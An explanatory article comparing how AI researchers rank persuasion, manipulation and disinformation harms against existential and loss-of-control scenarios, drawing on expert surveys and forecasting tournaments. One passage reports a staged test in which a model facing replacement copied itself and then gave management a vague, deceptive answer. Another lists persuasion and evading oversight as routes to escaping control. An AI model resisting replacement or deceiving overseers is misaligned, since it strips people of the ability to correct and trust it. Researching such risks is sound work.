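# Which AI harms researchers consider most realistic: persuasion and manipulation compared with existential scenarios

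## What is being ranked: persuasion, manipulation and existential scenarios

Since 2016 researchers have surveyed people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) about where the technology is heading and what could go wrong. The dangers in their questionnaires range from faked videos and political propaganda, which already circulate, to human extinction. The answers are hard to combine into a single ranking because the dangers overlap and the surveys put different questions to different people. Respondents may also interpret the same word differently. For example, "manipulation" may make one person think of a faked video of a candidate, and someone who works on AI safety think of an AI system that gets around human oversight by persuading its supervisors.

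### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reproduces a benign example, in which researchers instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to weaken a participant's belief in a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The participant argued that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel girders. GPT-4 agreed, but explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, long before it melts.

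Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for honest argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach persuades rationally by citing the proven health benefits of exercise but manipulates by shaming a client about his body, and may do both in one session. The coach can manipulate the client without lying, because deception is only one form of manipulation. Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 10,101 participants and found that it produced manipulative behaviour when they prompted it to.

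Scholars disagree on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Bengio and colleagues define it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *Recital 29*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, is broader and includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off could be manipulative under this broader definition, even though the user understands what it is doing.

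All this concerns the method of influence, not how much harm results. Good reasons can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who follows them and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can also help, since body shaming may get a man to the gym. Many ethicists nevertheless consider manipulation wrong whatever its results, which may be one reason it worries people even where no one has measured a large harm.

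Misinformation is false content in general. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, that is misinformation, even if nobody intended it. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads knowing it is false. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy organisations, warns of deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. A call in a cloned voice that deliberately gives the wrong polling day would be an example. A fake video that its maker posted as disinformation becomes only misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on.

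Personalisation (also called microtargeting) means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the person or group that receives it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example of a phishing email, a message designed to trick its reader into clicking a link or giving up data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the email using an AI-written profile of the target. It compliments the recipient on a recent paper about detecting phishing and offers a place in a research project. Personalisation can also be innocent, as when a doctor explains a treatment in terms of the patient's own history.

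An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed campaign to shift opinion or behaviour. For example, a ministry might pay a contractor to run five hundred accounts that pose as residents of a foreign city and complain about its mayor. This would be an influence operation even if the complaints were accurate, because the accounts are coordinated and conceal who runs them.

Automated advocacy is the use of AI to write and send letters, comments or appeals that press officials or the public to support a cause. Suppose a trade association has a language model turn one position paper into ten thousand differently worded letters to a regulator, each sent in the name of a real member who agreed to it. Even if every letter is truthful, the regulator may badly misjudge how strongly the members feel. Consumers already use AI to write their own complaints. Bengio and colleagues cite an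 estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to secure compensation than complaints people wrote themselves.

The way survey designers categorize risks affects the ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 24 risks, with separate entries for inadvertent falsehoods, large-scale disinformation and the targeted manipulation of individuals. When respondents may choose only three items, people who share one broad worry about false information can split their choices among several narrow categories instead of all choosing a single broad one.

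### Near-term harm, loss of control and existential scenarios

Near-term harm is harm that is already occurring or that people expect within about five years, such as sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-assisted scams. It can be of any size. Saeri and colleagues, for example, used a five-year horizon and offered their experts a level of harm that begins at a million deaths.

An existential scenario is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Much of the worry is about a world in which people survive but have no say in what happens to them. In their autumn 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues combined both outcomes in one question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A catastrophe that killed a hundred million people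 would not be existential in this sense if the survivors could rebuild.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop. This definition is deliberately broad and includes brief, harmless episodes. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for graver scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For these to occur, they write, AI systems must have the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. A laboratory test of Claude Opus 3, another Anthropic model, illustrates some of the behaviour involved. Researchers told the model to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it was about to be replaced. In a follow-up exchange, someone posing as management asked why a copy of the model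 had turned up on another server. The model answered that it was not sure how that could have happened, although it had recommended being vague in its written reasoning. The researchers had staged the situation and could end it at any time, so the test showed one element of loss of control but not an actual case of it.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form of loss of control, which does not require a scheming AI. In this form, people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control.

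Persuasion and existential danger overlap. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape control, along with deception and evading oversight. A survey respondent who rates manipulation as a grave danger may be thinking of the next election, or of a system that convinces an engineer not to shut it down.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

Someone who calls a danger the most realistic may mean that it is already happening, that it is the most likely to happen, that it deserves the most worry, or that it would be the most severe. Sexual deepfakes are realistic in the first sense because they already exist. An estimate of likelihood needs a probability and a date. When respondents rate how much a danger worries them, they combine likelihood and severity in proportions they don't disclose. Severity may mean the damage if the event occurs, or that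 damage weighted by the chance of it occurring. Risk managers usually combine severity and likelihood. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

An example shows how much hangs on this. All the numbers in it are invented, and they describe no real estimate.

| Invented harm | Chance within five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
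|---|---|---|---|
| False medical advice from chatbots | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| AI agents escape control and cause mass death | 0.1% | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

Expected deaths are the chance of a harm multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The false medical advice is 900 times as likely as the escaped agents, but the escaped agents account for about 111 times as many expected deaths. The same estimates therefore give opposite rankings, depending on whether the question is about likelihood or expected deaths.

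The second ranking is also fragile, because it depends on the 0.1% figure, which has no historical frequency behind it. The two harms have equal expected deaths when the chance of the larger one is nine in a million. A respondent who puts that chance at one in a million expects 100 deaths from it and would place the medical advice first in both rankings. Few people can say which of those two estimates they believe.

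The ranking changes again if researchers use a short severity scale instead of counting deaths. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the probabilities of five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Expected severity is the average level, weighted by the probability an expert gives each one. A thousand deaths falls into level 4 and a hundred million into level 5. If each invented harm counts as negligible when it fails to happen, the medical advice scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and the escaped agents score 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.004, so the medical advice ranks first again. A hundred million deaths is a hundred thousand times as many as a thousand, but only one level higher on the scale. Rare and enormous harms therefore tend to rank low on expected severity, whereas they can dominate a ranking by expected deaths even when their probability is tiny and uncertain.

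### What the questions measure

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These ratings are not estimates of probability or damage. A respondent who gives the highest rating may consider the scenario almost certain, or unlikely but terrible, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish between these reasons.

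Respondents to an open question get no list of dangers, so their answers measure salience, meaning which dangers they think of unprompted. The researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, and respondents may leave out dangers they would have rated highly on a list.

In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see each other's reasons in between. Saeri and colleagues held three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. After each of the first two rounds, they showed the panel the distribution of ratings and the anonymous written reasons, and the experts could revise their answers. This can resolve disagreements caused by a misread definition, and anonymity removes some of the pressure to defer to famous colleagues, though the group's considered opinion may still be wrong. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise,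 but all of them could pick three top concerns from the whole list in a separate question, so even a single Delphi study can produce two rankings that measure different things.

A probability forecast attaches a number to a defined event, ideally with a deadline. Forecasts are useful because people can later compare them with what happened, although nobody could do so after human extinction. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the numbers people give, which researchers call a framing effect. To check for this, Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of their participants different versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. One version asked about future AI advances in general, another asked about human inability to control advanced AI, and a third set a limit of one hundred years.

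### Who answers

Published machine-learning researchers are the largest group. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues in the preceding year. These researchers know how AI systems work and how quickly they have improved. But they have no unusual skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out, and research on a topic like image recognition gives them no particular insight into voters.

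AI governance and safety specialists study the harms themselves, in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Saeri and colleagues required members of their panel to have two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Specialists can distinguish risks that look alike to outsiders. But many of them presumably chose the field because its dangers worried them, and Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than the rest of the profession.

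Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, typically on political and economic questions that were resolved within months or a few years. They have practice with small probabilities but usually know less about the technology than subject experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. It is hard to tell whether the experts know something the superforecasters don't or are simply more alarmed, because a good record on elections and oil prices does not obviously carry over to an event without precedent.

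## Before 2023: manipulation and extinction were studied apart

Researchers rarely asked the same people about both propaganda and extinction until a survey of 2,778 AI researchers did so in autumn 2023. Work on misuse covered the next few years and compared different kinds of attack. Surveys of machine-learning researchers were mostly about when AI would overtake humans, with a question or two on whether the result would be good or terrible. Some people worked on both topics. Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, for example, co-wrote a 2018 report on misuse and a 2016 survey that covered extinction.

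### The 2018 forecast of automated persuasion

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), appeared a year later and considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security, and left unintended harm to the literature on AI safety. It cited researchers' forecasts of human-level AI but placed the consequences outside its main scope.

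Brundage and colleagues expected automated persuasion because software could remove a trade-off that attackers have always faced. A generic phishing email costs almost nothing to send to a million people, but nearly all of them ignore it. A tailored email works better, but somebody has to pick a worthwhile victim, study that person's contacts and write a convincing message. Software that does the research and writing can give the attacker both scale and precision. Brundage and colleagues expected the same to happen to propaganda. They noted that public social media profiles already revealed a fair amount about personality, so a campaign could send each voter in a swing district the message most likely to work on that voter. Software could also identify the influential members of a network, whom the campaign would then bribe or mislead.

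Brundage and colleagues also expected convincing fake video and audio. People would believe in events that never happened, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as a forgery. Face-swapped videos, which became known as deepfakes, began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, while the researchers were still writing. They also argued that a disinformation campaign can do damage without persuading anyone, because authoritarian governments and political groups that thrive on distrust benefit when readers stop trusting what they see online.

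The evidence for this was thin. Researchers at ZeroFox had shown that an automated system could write tailored tweets that got many people to click on a link. People had also used automated accounts to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, but Brundage and colleagues thought it unclear how well this had worked. They based their forecast mainly on general properties of AI, such as low cost and ease of copying. They explained why persuasion would become cheaper and more precise, but did not estimate how many votes or beliefs it would change, and did not rank it against other threats.

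### The crime ranking of 2019

A ranking came from University College London (UCL). Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, describe a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 delegates. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (including the police, defence and the Home Office) and seven from companies. Most worked in Britain. They considered crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years, including acts that were still legal at the time, and judged each on four criteria:

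- harm to victims or society, on the assumption that the crime succeeds
- criminal profit, meaning how far the criminal achieves the aim, which may be money, terror or somebody's ruined reputation
- achievability, given the technology and data the crime requires
- defeatability, which despite its name received a high score when a crime was hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

The delegates worked in groups of four to six and used a simplified form of Q-sorting, a method in which people arrange items on a grid of fixed shape. The grid had 16 squares in seven columns, with one square at each end and four in the middle, so a group could name only one crime as the most harmful and had to place most of the others near the average. Each group filled in a separate grid for each criterion.

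Caldwell and colleagues merged similar crimes, leaving 18. They scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups and standardised them so that all four criteria had the same mean and spread. They added achievability and defeatability to measure how likely each crime was to succeed, and harm and profit to measure its impact. Each crime's overall score was the lower of these two sums, so a crime had to score high on both to rank high.

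Audio and video impersonation ranked first. Delegates imagined a fraudster who video-calls elderly parents, posing as their child, and asks for money, or fake footage of a public figure behaving disgracefully. Impersonation scored highly on all four criteria. Delegates considered it difficult to defeat, and Caldwell and colleagues suggest that the only effective defence might be a general distrust of visual evidence, which would itself harm society. The other five crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, the disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Many of these crimes involve deception, often for money. Only impersonation and fake news are obviously connected with elections.

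UCL announced the result in August 2020 in a press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which gives the number of crimes as 20. The headline accurately reports the result, which rests on two days of discussion among 31 people. Caldwell and colleagues describe their way of combining the criteria as only broadly indicative, and they acknowledge that anxieties at the time about election interference and disinformation shaped the ratings. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release.

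The exercise did not consider extinction. It was about crime, so it required a human offender, and the organisers' briefing described AI with general abilities as a distant prospect.

### Extinction in surveys of AI researchers

People worried about such systems had begun surveying experts some years earlier. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wanted to know how opinion was distributed, because some people saw significant risks to humanity within a few decades while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

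For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 responded. Most questions were about timing, but one was about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best. The published list of topics includes AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but not misuse or manipulation.

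Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put a similar question to conference authors in September and October 2019. They sent part of the sample a corrected survey in March 2020 because of a technical error, and published the results in June 2022. Of the 373 people who answered the question about long-run effects, some had also taken part in 2016. The median for "extremely bad" was 2% this time.

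The evidence that researchers had become less worried is weak. Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition for most respondents, asking them to imagine machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that such rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with 2016. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an average outlook of 0.59, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good". The 2016 average was 0.52, and the difference was not statistically significant.

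AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. It reports contacting about 4,271 researchers and receiving 738 responses, some of them partial. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reports a median probability of 5% for the "extremely bad" outcome, the same as in 2016. Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving this outcome at least a 10% chance and a quarter giving it no chance.

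Grace had come to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since respondents might have had something milder than extinction in mind, so she added two questions explicitly about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was human inability to control advanced AI. One person could not consistently give both answers, because a disaster caused by loss of control is also a disaster caused by AI. But different people answered the two questions, about 150 each, and Grace points out that the median lay close to the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers. A few respondents either way could have moved it. This is another reason to give little weight to the gap between 2% in 2019 and 5% in the other two years.

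Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They analysed 327 responses from people with at least two recent publications in the field, about 5% of those who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

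Some respondents complained that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have accepted a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose the data, the design and the uses. "Plausible" is also vague, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 50% might both agree with the statement. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, not an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

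### The forecasting tournament of 2022

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to get more than one-off answers. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in fields relevant to existential risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

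The organisers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates, but it did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. After months of argument, the AI experts still put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

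On one of the tournament's shorter-range questions, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence that they underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

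The tournament compared AI with other global threats, such as nuclear war and climate change, but not with propaganda or fraud.

### Why the figures do not fit into one ranking

By the end of 2022, one publication had ranked deepfakes first and another had reported a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but these were answers to different questions.

| Exercise | Answers collected | Period in question | Kind of answer |
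|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | Long run, no deadline | Probability, given machines that can do every task |
| Caldwell and colleagues | February 2019 | 15 years | Position among 18 crimes |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2019–March 2020 | Long run, no deadline | Probability, given machines at human level or above |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | This century | Share of people who find a catastrophe plausible |
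| Grace | June–August 2022 | Long run, no deadline | Probability, given machines that can do every task |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Until 2100 | Probability of extinction |

The UCL grid ranked crimes relative to each other, so some crime had to come first even if all 18 had been trivial. A 5% probability for an extremely bad outcome does not show whether the respondent worries more about that outcome or about propaganda.

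Adding extinction to the UCL list would not have solved the problem, because an item's overall score is the lower of two sums (harm plus profit, and achievability plus defeatability). For example, if delegates had given AI-caused extinction invented scores of 4 on the first sum and −2 on the second, its overall score would be −2, and a fraud with 0.5 on both would rank above it. The number of deaths would make no difference, since the grid has no square beyond "most harmful" and harm plus profit is not the lower sum.

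The respondents were different too. Those who ranked crimes in London, including police officers, were not asked how likely extinction was, and the machine-learning authors were not asked to rank crimes. Michael and colleagues came closest to raising both worries with the same people. Their questionnaire included the statement about catastrophe and another saying that it is unethical to release a system "which can easily be used in harmful ways". But respondents judged each statement separately, and none mentioned manipulation.

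## 2023: a survey of 2,778 researchers puts false information first

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved, and false information ranked first. In the same survey, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the median was 5% for most wordings of the question. Grace and colleagues released the results as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025.

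### Who took part

The organisers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

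AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the organisers offered $50 to about a thousand randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another thousand. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone the money or an equivalent donation to charity. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because mentioning risk might have attracted people who were already worried. The survey closed on 24 October.

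To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so the questions below often have far fewer than 2,778 answers.

### The concern ratings

A subset of 1,345 respondents said whether each of the eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table lists the scenarios from most to fewest "extreme" answers.

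| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by favouring certain individuals | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
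| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | at least a third |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | at least a third |
| People spend more time with AI and less with each other | at least a third |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | at least a third |
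| Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | at least a third |

Grace and colleagues print exact shares for six scenarios and show the other five only as bars in a chart. AI Impacts reports that each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of respondents. For six of the eleven, the share was more than half. Only five of those six have printed shares, so the sixth must be one of the scenarios shown only in the chart.

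With 1,345 respondents, the sampling error on these shares is about plus or minus two percentage points. False information's seven-point lead over manipulation is too large to be chance. The order of the next three scenarios is less certain. The scenario involving engineered viruses and other dangerous tools ties for third on the combined share but drops to fifth if only "extreme" answers count.

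The wording of the first item probably helped it rank first. It was hard to deny in October 2023 that AI makes false information easy to spread, and a respondent could find this very concerning without believing that the false information changes many minds. The second item is a stronger claim because it describes an effect on public opinion, and somewhat fewer respondents were worried about it.

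Two of the eleven items come close to loss of control. A catastrophe caused by a system with badly set goals ranked seventh on "extreme" answers, and a shrinking human role in decisions ranked tenth. None of the items mentions extinction.

### What the same researchers said about extinction

All respondents received the long-run question from the earlier surveys, in which they assumed that machines exist that can do every task and divided 100% among five outcomes. Each respondent also received one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, which differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a 100-year limit.

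| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Respondents giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that, on the long-run question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

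### Why the two results do not contradict each other

The researchers could worry most about deepfakes and still see a 5% chance of extinction because these were answers to different questions. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread falsehoods can reasonably call that an extreme concern while giving extinction a 5% chance.

The concern ratings also cover a shorter period, thirty years, whereas three of the four questions about extinction have no deadline and the fourth allows a century. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, only six years before the thirty-year period ends in 2053. A respondent who expects the gravest danger to come from such machines could therefore expect most of it after 2053 and still give a high probability of eventual extinction.

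Respondents could also give "extreme concern", the highest rating, to as many scenarios as they liked. Somebody who considers deepfakes a serious threat to elections and runaway AI the worst thing that could ever happen may give both the same rating. The 86% is therefore a poor measure of how worried respondents are, though it is a good measure of how many are worried.

The two sets of numbers are quite consistent. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, and at least a third were substantially or extremely concerned about each of the two scenarios in which AI has the wrong goals. These could largely be the same people. Readers can't tell from the published percentages, but they can check the anonymised answers, which the organisers have released.

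The survey does not show that researchers consider false information the greater danger in every sense. If a 5% chance of extinction is roughly right, extinction would come first in almost any ranking by expected deaths. However, expected deaths cannot be calculated from the survey, because "disempowerment" may leave everybody alive and nobody estimated how many people false information would kill.

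### Framing effects

The median answers to the first two of these direct questions were the same in 2023 as in 2022, 10% for inability to control AI and 5% for AI advances in general. The 2023 samples were several times larger, so the gap that Grace found between the two questions in 2022 is less likely to have been an accident of small samples.

The medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the difference between the answers to the two questions. On the question with the lower median, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% on the other. The means differ by about three percentage points, so mentioning loss of control may raise estimates a little, but it does not double them.

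Another inconsistency is harder to explain. Respondents to the long-run question had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, while respondents to the direct questions did not. The mean estimate was 9% with this assumption and 16.2% without it, although the assumption should raise the estimate if extinction depends mainly on such machines. Some respondents may not have counted disempowerment as "extremely bad". The format may also have lowered the long-run estimate, since people who must divide 100% among five boxes may put something in each, leaving less for the last one.

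Lay people can be far more sensitive to wording than this. In a study cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when they had seen example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think that quantitative training may protect AI researchers from so large a swing. They did not show their own respondents such examples, so some who answered 5% might have given a much lower number after seeing the odds of, say, a lightning strike.

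Grace and colleagues report no alternative wordings for the concern ratings, so we don't know how the 86% would change if the first item didn't include the word "deepfakes". Their comparison with opinion polls suggests that descriptions matter. In one American poll, 68% of voters considered mass unemployment caused by AI an important concern. Among the researchers, 47% were concerned about a more extreme scenario, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless. The wording may explain part of the difference, though the surveys also sampled different groups.

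### Are these people good forecasters?

The respondents' timing forecasts give reason for doubt. One group estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect similar dates, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the 69-year gap. The date for tasks also differed by 17 years depending on whether respondents gave a year for a set probability or a probability for a set year.

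Respondents' predicted dates shifted by decades depending on the format of the question, so their estimates of something as remote as the end of humanity are unlikely to be stable. The organisers also estimate that the median respondent spent only 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little" about it. Perhaps the arguments for danger are good and people accept them once they look closely, or perhaps people who are frightened of AI read more about it. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single survey. That would take a study that followed people while they learned about the subject, ideally people who had not chosen to learn about it.

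### Did worried researchers volunteer?

The survey's 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, since the views of the other 85% are unknown. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this rate is normal for a survey of this size and contrasts it with the 4% response rate of *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

She also gives several reasons to believe that alarmed researchers did not produce the 5% median. The most persuasive is that the median is still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to campaign about extinction.

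Respondents who objected to the questions could also have quit, leaving a more worried sample, but 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% quit early and another 5% skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least a thousand citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author. Neither imbalance seems to have changed the results much. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, and 59% of the heavily cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. These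 checks would miss differences of opinion unrelated to job, citations or the other characteristics examined. They also concern forecasts about advanced AI, so they provide little reassurance about the concern ratings.

### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from researchers who distrusted the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of machines that not every researcher expects. The second objection is fair for the long-run question, but it does not apply to the three direct questions about extinction, where the estimates were at least as high.

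Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the organisers invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. This is the most damaging complaint about the extinction figures, because two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of an engineered plague and of people slowly handing decisions over to machines. A government would need quite different policies for each.

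Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish at those conferences would presumably have shown more concern about bias and inequality, so leaving them out may have affected the ranking of scenarios more than the median estimate of extinction risk.

Others were suspicious of the survey's funding because some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please funders, and that much of the money was spent on reducing bias by paying respondents. That makes deliberate distortion less likely, but people who think about extinction a lot could still write questions that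 seem natural to them but strange to Dietterich.

Some people who take extinction seriously have criticized the concern ratings. They argue that anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance should consider deepfakes a minor matter, so the ratings must reflect what it is socially acceptable to worry about. Some evidence fits this view. In a 2023 poll of American voters, about 80% considered misinformation an important concern, close to the researchers' 86%, which would be surprising if the researchers were drawing mainly on technical knowledge. More than half of the researchers also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

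But the researchers may agree with the public because the public is right. They answered anonymously and had little to gain from giving a respectable opinion. They may also have been thinking of the chatbots and image generators of 2023 when they rated deepfakes, and of hypothetical machines when they considered extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

By the time of the survey, researchers had been arguing for months about whether extinction deserved so much attention. In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention false information or any other present harm. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads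 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Critics replied that warnings about the end of humanity do damage because they draw limited attention, research money and legislators' time away from discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions, which are less dramatic but already happening. Van Erven goes further and calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that distracts from urgent, mundane problems.

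Press coverage of the survey gives the critics some support. According to Scientific American, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on the 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Readers who saw only those headlines would not have learned that false information was the researchers' most widespread concern.

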